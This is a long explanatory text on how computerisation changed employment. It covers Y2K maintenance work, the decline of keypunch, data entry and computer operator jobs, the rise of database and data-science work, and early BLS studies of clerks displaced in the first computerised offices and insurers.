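European firms had to convert their systems to the euro at about the same time as they were fixing the year 2000 date problem. Capers Jones, a software consultant, examined how the two jobs would affect demand for programmers. He estimated that the United States had just over 2 million software workers in 1998. The National Research Council considers his estimate a rough indication at best, because he extrapolated from his own firm's clients.

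In the Norwegian surveys, maintenance rose from 59% of combined development and maintenance work in 1993 to 73% in 1998, then fell to 66% in 2003. Veld and Krogstie attribute the peak largely to year-2000 work. Development fell from 30% to 17% of all work and then partly recovered, so computer departments seem to have moved people from building new systems to repairing old ones. Each survey covered only about 50 organisations, so some of the movement could be chance. Maintenance was also back at 73% in 2013, when there was no such deadline, so year-2000 work probably doesn't explain the whole of the 1998 figure.

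Some organisations probably replaced their old programs instead of repairing them. About a third of the main systems in the 1998 survey were written in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, compared with less than 1% in 2003. The share of systems more than ten years old fell from 18% to 8%. The surveys reached mostly different organisations, but the change is large.

The year-2000 work was reinstatement too, but only temporary, since a corrected date calculation didn't need correcting again in 2001.

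### Building a stock and then maintaining it

Beaudry, Green and Sand argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that demand for skilled work as a whole followed the same course, rising during the rush to build computer systems and falling once they were in place. They put the turning point in the United States at around 2000.

In most economic models of computers and skill, skilled people produce this year's output. In theirs, skilled people build up a stock of what they call organisational capital, which covers new systems and the new ways of running a firm that go with them. The stock changes each year according to

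change in stock = skilled work − δ × stock,

where δ is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date in a year. While firms are building, they need many skilled people. Once they have the stock they want, they need only enough to replace what goes out of date.

Suppose a firm wants to build systems that represent 50 person-years of work, and wants them in five years. If 10% of the stock goes out of date each year, the firm needs about 12 people while it builds and 5 afterwards. At a rate of 2%, it needs about 10 people and then only 1. At 20%, it needs about 15 and then 10. The less upkeep the systems need, the more sharply demand for workers falls once they are built. Beaudry and colleagues use a rate of 10% in the simulation that illustrates their model, though they chose the numbers arbitrarily.

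In the model, demand falls after the boom but stays above its level before the technology arrived. Some graduates then have to take clerical and service jobs, pushing less educated people into worse jobs or out of work. Meanwhile, the finished systems continue to replace routine labour.

Investment in computers, other information equipment and software grew as a share of US output from 1960 to 2000, then dropped and kept declining. Software investment on its own levelled off. Employment in cognitive occupations (managers, professionals and technicians) grew faster between 1980 and 2000 than expected from the population's rising education. After 2000 it stalled, although education kept rising. Among graduates aged 25 to 34, the share in these occupations rose by 3.3 percentage points in the 1990s and fell by 3.1 points in the 2000s.

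Their evidence from consulting and computer services bears more directly on the mechanism, because firms that install new systems often hire outside help from this sector. The broader industry that contains it, business and repair services, employed 17% of young graduates in 1990, about 30% in 2000 and about 24% by the end of the 2000s. Beaudry and colleagues calculate that if these business services had kept growing as they did in the 1990s, and had kept the same proportion of their graduates in cognitive jobs, the overall share of young graduates in such jobs would not have fallen.

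The paper also compares 231 urban areas. For each extra percentage point that the share of people working as managers, professionals or technicians rose in the 1990s, the overall employment rate fell by about half a point more in the 2000s. This fits the idea that bigger building booms led to bigger busts. But the relationship explains only 7% of the variation between cities, and the paper describes such results as simple associations.

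Imports from China, which grew quickly after 2001 and eliminated many factory jobs, are another possible explanation. Beaudry and colleagues accept that trade may explain part of the loss of routine jobs, but doubt that imports of goods made by low-skilled labour would reduce the demand for managers and professionals. The decline in cognitive jobs also went well beyond manufacturing. Years of rising pay for accountants, lawyers and analysts may also have led firms to buy software that did some of their work. That would be ordinary displacement, and would not depend on a building phase having ended. Beaudry and colleagues also concede that they can't rule out an unusually strong boom around 2000 between two deep recessions, with no lasting change.

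The investment figures are weaker evidence than they look. As computers got cheaper, the share of output spent on them could fall even while firms added as much computing power as before. The year-2000 repairs probably raised spending on equipment and consultants just before the supposed turning point, exaggerating the fall that followed. The in-house part of the software figures doesn't show whether programmers had moved from building software to maintaining it, because of the half-time rule in the national accounts.

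For computer staff, the argument predicts too large a fall in employment. If maintenance makes up half or more of programming work, the drop in jobs after a building boom should be fairly mild. The model also assumes that firms want a fixed number of systems, but in practice building one application tends to give them ideas for the next. Employment growth for programmers, developers and systems analysts slowed from about 6% a year between 1970 and 2000 to 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2022, but the number of jobs still rose by a third in the later period.

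## Data entry, computer operation and data management

In 1970, the people who typed in data and ran computers outnumbered programmers and systems analysts by about eight to five. Programmers, developers and analysts have since become far more numerous. Most of the data entry and operating jobs have disappeared, even though computers now process far more data.

### Getting data in and results out

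Most computers of the 1960s could not read a time card, so a keypunch operator typed the employee's number and hours on a machine that punched them as holes into an 80-character card. A second operator put the card into a machine called a verifier and typed the same data again. If the keystrokes matched the holes, the verifier cut a notch in the edge of the card. If they didn't, the second operator had to find out which of them had made the mistake.

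Suppose a firm has 5,000 employees and each weekly time card takes 40 keystrokes. That makes 200,000 keystrokes, or 400,000 if a second operator retypes every card to verify it. At 8,000 keystrokes an hour, typing and verification take 50 hours, more than a full week's work for one person. If an operator hits one wrong key in a thousand, the first typing leaves about 200 errors in the payroll. The second typing doubles the labour but catches nearly all these errors, because two operators working separately will both go wrong on the same character only about once in a million.

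Verification could not catch a lost card, so sites used control totals. A clerk added up the hours on the paper time cards before they went for punching, then compared the sum with the total that the computer printed. If the two differed, a card was missing, had been entered twice, or contained a mistake.

The computer operator worked from the programmer's instruction sheet. The operator mounted the tapes and connected the equipment that the program needed, started the run and watched the console for errors. A single payroll could take dozens of runs, so keeping track of the tapes was a separate job, done by a tape librarian. Other staff checked the printed reports and sent them to the departments that had asked for them.

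All of these jobs appear in *EDP Jobs and Salaries* (1969), a survey by the trade magazine Business Automation of 2,367 computer sites with more than 82,000 staff. The average site had 35.4 data processing employees, of whom only 6.9 were programmers and 4.4 were systems analysts. The remaining staff, about 24 people or two-thirds of the total, did everything else, including management.

The survey article doesn't give averages for the other jobs, but the staffing shares Critchlow and colleagues found at medium and large sites provide a rough estimate. A site of 35 people would have had 8 to 11 keypunch operators, about 8 people running the computer and its attached machines, and 3 or 4 managers. The remaining four or so presumably did jobs such as filing tapes and checking totals. Two-thirds of the sites in the magazine's survey ran the computer for more than one shift, so they needed more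 than one crew.

An average of 35 probably overstates the size of an ordinary site, because a few very large ones can pull an average up.

Junior keypunch operators in these departments averaged $78 to $98 a week, depending on the region, about half of what junior systems analysts earned ($166 to $196).

### The forecasts for 1980

In their 1974 bulletin, Critchlow and colleagues expected the two biggest support jobs to change, with fewer keypunch operators and more computer operators. They reasoned that punched cards were slow, error-prone and increasingly expensive, that other ways of entering data were improving, and that the new equipment, including terminals, would need computer operators to run it.

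Hunt and Hunt's *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986) gives two sets of employment figures. One comes from census data, which they adjusted so that 1970 and 1980 use the same categories. The other comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey.

| Occupation | BLS figure for 1970 | BLS forecast for 1980 | 1980, census | 1980, household survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
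| Keypunch operators | 300,000 | 235,000 | 382,000 | 271,000 |
| Computer and peripheral equipment operators | 150,000 | 275,000 | 392,000 | 535,000 |
| Total | 450,000 | 510,000 | 774,000 | 806,000 |

The forecast for computer operators was much too low by either measure. In *Occupational winners and losers* (1982), Leon found that operators had become the largest computer occupation by 1980, making up nearly 40% of all computer personnel.

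The census shows the number of keypunch operators rising by about a third between 1970 and 1980, while the household survey shows a slight fall from 284,000 in 1972. Yet the two sources' totals for keypunch and computer operators combined are within 5% of each other, which suggests that they divided workers between the two occupations differently. By 1980 many people typed data at a keyboard with a screen, and they could reasonably have described that as either data entry or operating a computer. The combined total is therefore the better test of the forecast, and it was more than 50% above the BLS figures.

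Hunt and Hunt's census figures also give an upper limit on how many keypunch jobs computers created. In 1950, before any business had a computer, 75,000 keypunch operators were already punching cards for tabulating machines. The census counted 290,000 operators in 1970, so computers could have added at most 215,000 jobs, and fewer if firms would otherwise have kept buying tabulating machines.

The early figures for computer operators look too low. The census series shows only about 2,000 in 1960, when the country had about 5,400 computers, so most of the people running those machines must have been counted under other occupations. Part of the rapid growth in the 1960s probably came from reclassifying such workers as computer operators.

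### Why keypunching did not shrink sooner

BLS staff had good reasons to expect a decline in the 1970s. A terminal, a keyboard connected directly to the computer, allowed the person who handled a transaction to enter it too. An airline ticket agent typed in a booking while the customer waited, so no keypunch operator had to copy it from a form later. An official at one computer manufacturer expected people outside the computer occupations to do 90% of all terminal work.

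Optical readers were the other threat to keypunch jobs. They could read only one or a few typefaces, so they worked best on forms that a company printed, sent out and got back, such as electricity bills. One official thought a sophisticated reader could replace about ten keypunch operators. Others pointed out that readers were expensive and that few customers were asking for them.

The evidence from computer users was more mixed. Of the 132 sites that gave usable information, 21 had terminals. Seven of these reported fewer card punchers and five reported no change, while one had added data entry staff because its terminal was slower than the keypunch machines it replaced. Five sites had optical readers, and three of them had cut their keypunch staff. One had moved 90% of its data entry to the reader but cut its keypunch staff by only 20%. Another had kept all its operators and was handling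 more data.

Suppose a firm's data doubles over ten years while terminals and readers come to handle a third of it. The keypunch operators then have a third more to type. If the new equipment handles two-thirds instead, their work falls by a third. New machines can therefore spread for years before the number of operators drops, and the drop can then be fast. Nobody seems to have measured the volume of data in a way that would show when the operators' work began to shrink.

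Key-to-disk systems, which spread in the 1970s, replaced punched cards but not the operators, who now typed data onto a magnetic disk. The operators, by then usually called data entry keyers, still sat at a keyboard all day copying from paper.

Employers could have cut keypunch jobs in the 1970s without layoffs, by not replacing everyone who left. Critchlow and colleagues expected about 175,000 keypunch operators, mostly women with family responsibilities, to leave the labour force during the decade. Even with 65,000 fewer jobs by its end, employers would have needed to fill about 110,000 vacancies.

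### How operators lost their work

Employers needed computer operators to load one job after another, but better software gradually took over this work. Operating systems began to queue programs, assign equipment to them and start each one when the last had finished. Disk drives kept files permanently connected, so operators had fewer tapes to fetch and mount. Robotic libraries later handled many of the tapes that remained.

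Smaller computers also reduced the need for operators. In the 1974 bulletin, an official at one manufacturer estimated that a minicomputer needed only a tenth as many computer staff as a large machine, but expected so many to be sold that total employment would still rise. A personal computer needed no separate operator, because the person who wanted the result ran the program.

When Hunt and Hunt wrote in 1986, this had not yet hurt operators. The household survey showed 588,000 of them in 1982, nearly three times as many as ten years earlier, and the number was still growing in 1984. Hunt and Hunt thought new applications such as electronic mail and word processing would create more work for operators if firms ran them on central machines, but might reduce it if they ran on microcomputers. Much office work moved to personal computers. Central machines later returned as servers, but by then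 software did most of the loading and scheduling.

The official categories changed in 1983, so it's hard to say exactly when the number of computer operators peaked, but the size of the fall is clear enough. BLS counted about 86,000 operators in 2010 and 36,800 in 2018, when employment was about 94% below its 1982 level. Business Insider reported the 2018 figure along with a forecast of 28,000 for 2028.

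### The long decline of data entry

Data entry held up better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The 30 occupations with the largest employment declines, 2006-2016* lists 313,000 keyers in 2006, and its *Fastest declining occupations* (2026) lists 131,800 in 2025. About one American worker in 256 was a keypunch operator in the 1980 census, compared with about one job in 1,300 in data entry in 2025.

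Terminals had begun to reduce the amount of data that firms needed staff to copy, and the internet reduced it further. Customers who order online type in their own names, addresses and card numbers without pay, so the firm needs nobody to copy them. Scanners and direct links between companies' computers removed more of the copying.

BLS has forecast a decline in this occupation many times. In the 1970s it expected the fall too early, but its more recent forecasts have been too cautious:

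| Starting year | Jobs then | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 300,000 | 235,000 in 1980 | 271,000 or 382,000 in 1980 |
| 2006 | 313,000 | 299,000 in 2016 | 187,300 in 2018 |
| 2010 | 234,700 | 218,800 in 2020 | 187,300 in 2018 |
| 2018 | 187,300 | 143,900 in 2028 | 131,800 in 2025 |
| 2025 | 131,800 | 98,200 in 2035 | |

By 2025 employment was already below the level forecast for 2028. The recession that began in late 2007 may explain part of the error in the 2006 forecast, but it hardly explains the errors in the later ones. If the new forecast is also too high, there will be fewer than 98,200 keyers by 2035.

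### Database administration and data science

The changes that removed data entry jobs also made data cheaper to collect. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study for Congress, predicted that falling costs would lead organisations to gather more kinds of information and use them for new purposes. Organisations then needed people to organise, protect and interpret the information.

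Each early program usually had its own files. An employee's address might be in the payroll file, the pension file and the personnel file, and a clerk who changed one could easily forget the others. A database stores the address once and lets several programs use it. This saves typing and prevents contradictions, but one fault can stop payroll, pensions and personnel at the same time. Database administrators decide how to arrange the data and who may see or change it. They also make backups, restore the data after a failure and find out why a search has become slow.

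The official classification has listed database administrators as a separate occupation since its 2000 revision. Before that, statisticians mostly counted them among systems analysts and other computer specialists. The 2018 revision separated database architects, who design databases, from the administrators who run them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Database Administrators and Architects* gives 144,500 jobs for the two combined in 2025.

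Data scientists arrived later. They write programs to find patterns in large data sets, often with statistical models or machine learning, and present the results to decision-makers. For example, a data scientist at a retailer might use past orders to estimate how much stock each shop will need next month. O*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists*, part of a government-sponsored database of occupations, puts business intelligence analysts under the same heading. Other data analysts work under many titles, such as market research analyst, so there is no good count of everyone who analyses data for a living.

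The Office of Management and Budget's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017) finalized the 2018 revision, which gave data scientists their own category. A guide from the Job Center of Wisconsin (2021) traces the group that includes them back to mathematical technicians and "other" mathematical occupations. The official figures therefore can't show how many people did the work before it had its own category. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists* puts employment at 245,900 in 2024, and Arizona State University's *Data Scientists* estimates about 270,000 for 2025.

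| Occupation | Jobs | Median yearly pay | Usual preparation | Forecast change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 (2025) | $41,340 | Training on the job | −25.5% |
| Database administrators and architects | 144,500 (2025) | $126,760 | Bachelor's degree | +4% |
| Data scientists | 245,900 (2024) | $112,590 | Bachelor's degree | +34% |

Database staff earn about three times as much as data entry keyers, and data scientists about 2.7 times as much. The skills have little in common, because keyers copy data quickly and accurately, usually without being expected to know what it is for, while data scientists have to understand what the data means and when not to trust it. O*NET OnLine puts data scientists and database administrators in the same preparation band, which corresponds to more than two and up to four years of occupation-specific training. Nearly three-quarters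 of the keypunch and peripheral equipment operators at the sites BLS visited for its 1974 bulletin had no schooling beyond high school.

These new jobs made up for the older ones in wages more than in numbers. Between the 1980 census and the latest counts, data entry and computer operation together lost roughly 605,000 jobs. Database work and data science now provide about 390,000, or two-thirds as many. At today's median pay, the new jobs provide about $46 billion a year in total wages. The lost jobs would provide about $25 billion if they paid what data entry pays now.

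This comparison overstates how far the new jobs offset the lost ones, because some people already managed databases in 1980 under other titles and the economy has grown since then. If data entry and computer operation had kept their 1980 share of employment, they would now provide about 1.35 million jobs. The 1.2 million missing jobs would pay about $49 billion in total, slightly more than the new jobs pay.

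### When the next version of the machine takes over the job

The number of tabulating-machine operators had risen and fallen in the same way earlier. It nearly tripled in the 1950s, to 27,000. Electronic computers then did the same work better, and by 1980 only about 3,300 operators were left.

Keypunching was one of the first computer jobs to decline, which doesn't fit well with Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, in which machines should take over the newest tasks last. People did keypunching because computers had no better way of getting data, and engineers had good reason to find one. The same is true of mounting tapes, and perhaps of labelling data for AI systems.

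Other computer jobs exist because cheaper computing lets people do things they would not have attempted before. A retailer with 200 shops could not have forecast sales of every product in every shop by hand. These jobs might last longer, since better machines give people more ideas for using them. But some jobs include both kinds of work. Database administrators help firms do new things with their data, but they also make backups and tune slow searches, which software increasingly does.

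Any estimate of the offset therefore depends heavily on when it is measured, and an early figure can be a poor guide to the long run. Suppose a firm had cut 70 clerical jobs by 1969 and had a computer department of 35 people, the average in the magazine's survey. The computer jobs would offset half of the loss. If two-thirds of the 24 people who were neither programmers nor analysts later leave, and the firm hires nobody else, the department shrinks to 19 and the offset falls to 27%.

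Counting only the keypunch jobs the firm eliminated can lead to the opposite error, because the firm might also have hired more programmers or a database administrator. Total employment in computer occupations kept growing after 1970 because programming and analysis added more jobs than data entry and machine operation eventually lost.

Computer jobs that pay more and require longer training can also decline. Network and computer systems administrators, who took over some of the operators' work of keeping central machines running, earn a median of $99,130 a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to fall from 323,600 in 2025 to 310,400 in 2035.

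## Jobs lost and created in the first computerised offices

Few employers recorded both the clerical jobs that a computer removed and the jobs it created. The best early evidence comes from the 20 offices in Weinberg's BLS study. About 700 clerical posts had gone a year after the computers arrived, and 915 people worked in the new computer groups. These figures don't show that the new jobs made up for the old ones, because they cover different offices, dates and kinds of work.

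### What BLS counted

BLS chose private offices that had been running a large computer on business data for at least a year by mid-1957. Three of the computers arrived in 1954, nine in 1955 and eight in 1956. These offices made up more than half of the companies then using large computers for clerical work. Seven were insurers, and the rest were in industries such as utilities, air transport, chemicals and steel. They averaged about 4,000 office workers each. The study left out government agencies, but BLS examined one separately in *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963), which covered the first stages of the tax service's changeover.

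In each office, BLS staff identified the units whose work had moved to the computer. They listed everyone who had worked in those units six months before the installation, then used personnel records to find where each person was a year after it. Eighteen offices supplied these records, for 2,815 people. Some of the moves, promotions and departures would have happened without a computer, but the study had no control group to measure how many.

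All but one of the offices had already mechanised much of this work with punched-card tabulating machines, so the computers replaced older machines as well as clerks. One insurer saved $215,000 a year by giving up 104 rented punched-card machines, more than two-thirds of the $300,000 it would have cost to rent the cheapest computer in the study. An office that moved straight from paper ledgers to a computer would probably have lost more clerical jobs.

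### What happened to the clerks

Of the 2,808 people whose records were complete enough to follow, more than half were still in the same position a year after the installation.

| A year after installation | Under 45 | 45 and over | All | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,059 | 439 | 1,498 | 53.3% |
| New position in the same unit | 460 | 92 | 552 | 19.7% |
| Moved to the computer group | 46 | 6 | 52 | 1.9% |
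| Moved to another unit | 218 | 61 | 279 | 9.9% |
| Quit | 322 | 6 | 328 | 11.7% |
| Retired or died | 3 | 39 | 42 | 1.5% |
| On leave | 34 | 1 | 35 | 1.2% |
| Discharged | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0.5% |
| Laid off | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Total | 2,164 | 644 | 2,808 | 100% |

Altogether 758 people, or 27%, left the affected units, and employment there fell by about 25%. The units therefore replaced hardly anyone who left.

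Most of those who stayed with the company did the same type of work as before. The biggest changes were among tabulating-machine operators, supervisors and people who sorted and filed. Many of the operators went back to clerical work without machines, such as posting and checking records. Nearly a third of those who stayed moved up a grade, and only 33 people moved down.

The grades don't show every loss. One insurer moved a tabulating-machine operator with 23 years' service to a routine clerical job several grades lower but kept the salary the same. About 5% of the supervisors ended up in more or less routine clerical or machine work, also without a pay cut.

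Some transfers did not reflect a need for clerks in another department. At one company, the president had promised that nobody would lose their job, so some departments took people they did not particularly need. The BLS counted these people as transfers, though the company had no real work for some of them.

### Why there were so few layoffs

The affected units lost about a quarter of their posts, but only nine people were laid off. High turnover accounts for much of the difference. About 15% of the staff left the company during the 18 months, more than three-quarters of them by quitting. Many were young women who BLS presumed were leaving to become housewives. If people kept leaving at that rate and the units hired nobody, employment would fall by 28% in three years, more than the offices actually cut.

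Offices had nearly three years on average to prepare, from the first studies of whether a computer was worthwhile to its normal operation. This included about 15 months of waiting for the machine to arrive. Many offices cut back on hiring during this period. Some used overtime or took on temporary workers, often married women, so that permanent staff could fill the vacancies later. The count of nine layoffs excludes temporary workers who arrived after BLS's starting date and left when the computer took over.

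Offices dealt with most of the remaining posts by transferring clerks, which was easy because the affected units made up only about 5% of office staff. An average office had to find places for about 18 people outside these units. If the rest of a 4,000-person office had the same turnover, nearly 600 people would have left it in 18 months, and the transferred clerks would have filled about 3% of those vacancies.

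This would have been much harder if the computer had taken over work throughout the office at once. A 25% cut in a 4,000-person office would have removed 1,000 posts. Normal departures would have covered about 600 of them in 18 months, and the other 400 people would have had no unaffected department to move to.

Growth also reduced the number of jobs lost. One manufacturer had needed five days to prepare a payroll for 2,000 employees. With the computer, it needed two days for 4,000, so the time per employee fell by 80% but the total time by only 60%. When BLS asked companies about their goals, 11 of the 20 ranked saving clerical labour first, by which they meant getting more work done with the same staff, not necessarily cutting jobs.

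The economy was doing well from 1955 to mid-1957, when most of these changes happened. In a recession, fewer people would have quit and other departments would have had fewer openings. Weinberg mentions one company whose business had shrunk by the end of 1958. It laid off some of the people whose work had gone to the computer, in order of seniority and with severance pay. The study's figures end before then.

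An International Labour Organization committee, drawn equally from governments, employers and workers, found much the same in other countries. Meeting in Cologne in late 1959, it agreed that office automation had not yet led to significant dismissals. But it noted that automation had generally arrived when business was good, and it declined to predict the later effects.

### Who got the computer jobs

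Most of the 915 computer jobs were skilled. Planning and programming accounted for 637, or about 70%. Another 77 people operated the computer's main console, 132 ran printers and other attached machines, and 69 were managers or supervisors. Half of the offices had computer groups of 29 people or fewer, but one large insurer's group had more than 200.

More than 80% of these people came from the same offices, but few had been doing the work that the computer took over. As a group, they differed a lot from the clerks in the affected units.

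| | Affected units | Computer groups | New hires in the computer groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,815 | 915 | 173 |
| Women | 53% | 11% | 10% |
| Aged 45 or over | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Did not finish high school | 17% | 5% | less than 1% |
| College graduates | 7% | 42% | 78% |

The median age was about 32 in both the affected units and the computer groups, so the age difference between them comes from the shortage of older people in computer work. The new hires were younger, with a median age of 26.

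Of the planners and programmers, 43.5% came from accounting and related professional work, and only a few came from routine clerical jobs. People who already operated office equipment had their best opening in running the machines attached to the computer, where half the operators had come from tabulating or keyboard machines. More than four in five of those who transferred into a computer group went up a grade.

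Employers usually looked for candidates throughout the office. Fourteen of the 20 gave aptitude tests to would-be programmers and analysts. One large insurer tested more than 500 employees to fill about 100 posts. The tests mostly measured reasoning and the ability to learn, and many offices used them only to rule people out before looking at work records and holding interviews.

Some of the barriers had little to do with ability. Officials said women changed jobs too often and that operators had to work late shifts. Most officials also preferred people aged 25 to 45, and many thought older employees less adaptable. The study gives several counterexamples, including a 47-year-old insurance correspondent with a high school education who became a programmer and whose pay rose from $129 to $162 a week. Some qualified older employees were reluctant to apply. One company promised not to show test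 results to supervisors, because candidates who had been out of school for years feared a poor score would count against them.

Only 52 of the 915 came from the affected units, because there were far more candidates elsewhere in the office. The affected units had about 5% of the office staff and supplied 7% of the people recruited internally, so the figures don't suggest that employers passed over these clerks in particular. The 52 may be slightly too low. Offices often chose and trained programmers while they waited for the computer, and BLS started following the clerks only six months before installation, so it would have missed anyone who had already left an affected unit to become a programmer.

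Some clerks may have gained indirectly, because about 690 people left other jobs in the same offices to do computer work. If an accountant became a programmer and a senior clerk took over the accounting job, someone from an affected unit could take the senior clerk's job. The number of vacated jobs was more than twice the 279 transfers from affected units to other departments. But BLS did not trace who filled those jobs, or how many the offices left empty.

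### Comparing the 700 lost jobs with the 915 new ones

BLS did not calculate an offset, but its figures allow a rough one. A 25% fall among 2,815 people is about 700 posts, so the 915 computer jobs come to 130% of the loss. Different assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Jobs lost | Computer jobs | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as they stand | 704 | 915 | 130% |
| Leave out two computer groups of average size | 704 | 824 | 117% |
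| Affected units would otherwise have grown like clerical work nationally | 855 | 915 | 107% |
| The same computer staff later takes over as much work again | 1,408 | 915 | 65% |
| Count only the people who ran the machines | 704 | 209 | 30% |

The second row adjusts for counting losses in only 18 offices but computer jobs in all 20. If the insurer with more than 200 computer staff was one of the two offices missing from the loss figures, the surplus of new jobs almost disappears.

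The third row allows for clerks the offices would have hired without a computer. Clerical employment in the United States grew by about 15% in the four years to the end of 1957. At that pace, the affected units would have gained about 150 jobs over the 18 months, and the computer removed the need for those jobs too.

How to count the programmers matters more than either of these adjustments. A programmer in 1957 might have been fixing the payroll already on the computer or preparing next year's sales forecasts. Offices were planning many more applications, including production scheduling, stockholder records and general accounting. Counting all 637 planners and programmers against the first few applications overstates the offset, since much of their work would remove clerical jobs only later, or produce reports that nobody had made before. Leaving them all out is also wrong, because the first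 applications could not have run without programmers. The study includes no breakdown of how they divided their time.

The fourth row shows what could happen as the computer took over more work. It assumes the second set of units is the same size as the first and loses the same share of its posts. In practice, the computer groups would probably have grown as well. Officials at some offices also said many staff changes happened more than a year after installation, so some losses from the first applications were still to come.

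The two counts were also taken at different times. BLS counted the computer groups when it visited, in mid-1957 or later. For an office that had installed its computer in 1954, the count of lost clerical jobs had ended at least a year and a half earlier.

Keypunching distorts the comparison in the other direction. About 450 people in the affected units operated keypunch or other keyboard machines, so any cuts among them count as jobs lost. But the figure of 915 excludes keypunch operators who prepared data for the computer. An office that moved ten operators from a tabulating unit to the computer's data preparation could therefore appear to have lost ten jobs and gained none.

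The new jobs probably offset a larger share of the lost wages than of the lost jobs. Offices tended to eliminate low-paid routine posts when they fell vacant, and put the new jobs near the top of the office pay scale. In one unionised office, programmers and console operators earned about 5% more than the best-paid accounting clerks. The study does not give the pay of the posts that disappeared, so the wage offset cannot be calculated.

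### Employment in the whole office

Total office employment, which includes both the clerks and the new computer staff, rose by an average of 7% at 17 of the offices between December 1953 and December 1957. This was less than half the national growth rate for clerical workers. It grew by more than 15% in six of the offices and fell in four.

Weinberg reads this gap of eight percentage points as a sign that computers slowed the growth of office work. They may have, but the direct job losses were too small to explain it. A 25% cut in units with 5% of the staff removes only about 1.25% of office jobs, and the 915 computer posts added back roughly 1.1%. Computers may also have let offices hire fewer people outside the affected units, and several offices reported less overtime and part-time work. But much of the gap probably had other causes, because only three of the 20 computers had arrived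 by the end of 1954 and the national figure covers every kind of industry.

### Insurance companies by 1963

A larger survey a few years later shows what happened after the first year. For *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent questionnaires to insurers in 1963 and received detailed answers from 206 companies that already had computers. Their computer units employed 15,238 people, about 4% of the companies' office staff.

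These units looked very different from the computer groups of the 1950s, mainly because the survey included keypunching and clerical support:

| Work | People | Share | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypunching and checking cards | 5,631 | 37.0% | 99% |
| Clerical support, such as coding and filing tapes | 3,429 | 22.5% | 82% |
| Planning, analysis and programming | 3,290 | 21.6% | 15% |
| Operating computers and attached machines | 2,221 | 14.6% | 13% |
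| Supervision and related work | 598 | 3.9% | 11% |
| Maintenance | 69 | 0.5% | 1% |

Women held 61% of the jobs, compared with 11% in the 20 offices. Most of the difference comes from which jobs BLS counted, since women's share of programming and machine operation was still small. The choice of which jobs to count also affects how far the jobs created offset those lost. If the 20 offices had employed keypunch operators in the same ratio to planners, machine operators and supervisors as the insurers did, they would have had about 840 keypunch operators in addition to the 915. Only some of those 840 jobs would have been new, since the offices already had keypunch operators.

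As in the earlier study, employers filled most computer jobs, about 72%, with existing employees. But only about 60% of programmers came from inside the company, compared with about 90% of console operators.

The survey's best evidence on total employment comes from comparing companies that had used computers for at least five years with companies that had started more recently:

| Growth in office employment | 1954–57 | 1957–60 | 1960–63 |
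|---|---|---|---|
| 54 companies with five or more years' experience | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| 127 companies with less experience | 10.7% | 10.2% | 10.6% |

Office employment at the early users grew faster than in the other group at first, but more slowly later. If it had matched the other group's growth from 1960 to 1963, the early users would have had about 6,600 more office workers by 1963. These figures include computer staff, so the new computer jobs had not made up for the slower growth.

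The comparison has weaknesses. Early users were generally larger, and their business may have grown more slowly, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics had other information suggesting this could not explain the whole difference. Some early users also took on extra clerks to convert their records in the 1950s, which would exaggerate the slowdown that followed. Both the more and less experienced groups had computers, so the table doesn't compare firms with and without them.

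Conversion required extra staff at first at 17 life insurers that had installed computers between 1954 and 1956. From 1956 to 1959, their office staff grew by 6.8%, while the number of policies they had in force grew by only 3.5%. From 1959 to 1962, staff grew by 1.6% and policies by 3.7%. Over the full six years, staff still grew slightly more than policies. The number of policies is a poor measure of output, because some policies need much more office work than others, but the comparison suggests that a count taken soon after installation could miss much of the eventual saving in staff.

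Insurers could save more labour by combining their records. At one company, clerks had maintained 14 separate files on the same policies, which a single master file on the computer could replace. Of 226 insurers that had a computer or were about to get one, 66 had begun to consolidate their files by 1963, but few had got very far. BLS thought consolidation might eventually save much more clerical labour than installing computers had.

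About two-thirds of the insurers said computers had reduced routine record-keeping jobs, and seven in ten said the same of tabulating-machine work. As in the 20 offices, layoffs were still rare because young clerks left often and the industry was expanding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected office employment in insurance to grow by only 5% to 10% between 1965 and 1975. It warned that insurers might offer fewer jobs to young women leaving high school, who in some towns had relied on insurers for work.

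## Effects on employment across firms and industries

The early Bureau of Labor Statistics studies of offices and insurers had no comparison group of firms without computers. Later researchers compared industries, firms or local labour markets that adopted computers at different times or to different degrees. Their results range from a substantial loss of clerical and managerial jobs to a 7% gain in staff, but the studies often counted different groups of workers.

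### Losses and partial recovery in the 1970s

Osterman's *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers* (1986) used a national survey of computer installations to compare American industries between 1972 and 1978. It found that computers substantially reduced the number of clerks and managers. The displacement was largest in the first few years, and clerical and managerial employment then increased. According to the National Academies' research review, *Technology and Employment* (1987), these later gains were generally too small to make up for the losses.

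One reason the jobs might come back is the productivity effect. Osterman also suggests that computers lead firms to reorganise. A chain of shops that starts getting weekly sales figures for each branch might, for instance, set up a planning department to use them, with its own managers and clerks. Reorganising takes time, and Osterman reads the delayed recovery as support for this idea. But customers can also be slow to respond to lower prices, so the delay is consistent with the productivity effect too.

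Osterman's estimate covers only clerks and managers. It omits programmers and systems analysts, who had the best-paid computer jobs, because official statistics counted them as professionals. The official classification of the 1970s counted keypunch and computer operators as clerical workers. If Osterman followed it, the estimate understates the loss among other clerks because it includes the growing number of computer operators.

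Comparing whole industries rather than firms avoids counting jobs that move from one firm to another as new jobs. If one bank takes customers from another and hires clerks to serve them, the industry's total employment hardly changes, and Osterman's method would rightly find little or no gain. The method's main weakness here is the short period studied. The National Academies reviewers thought the net loss might have been smaller, or might have disappeared, over a longer period.

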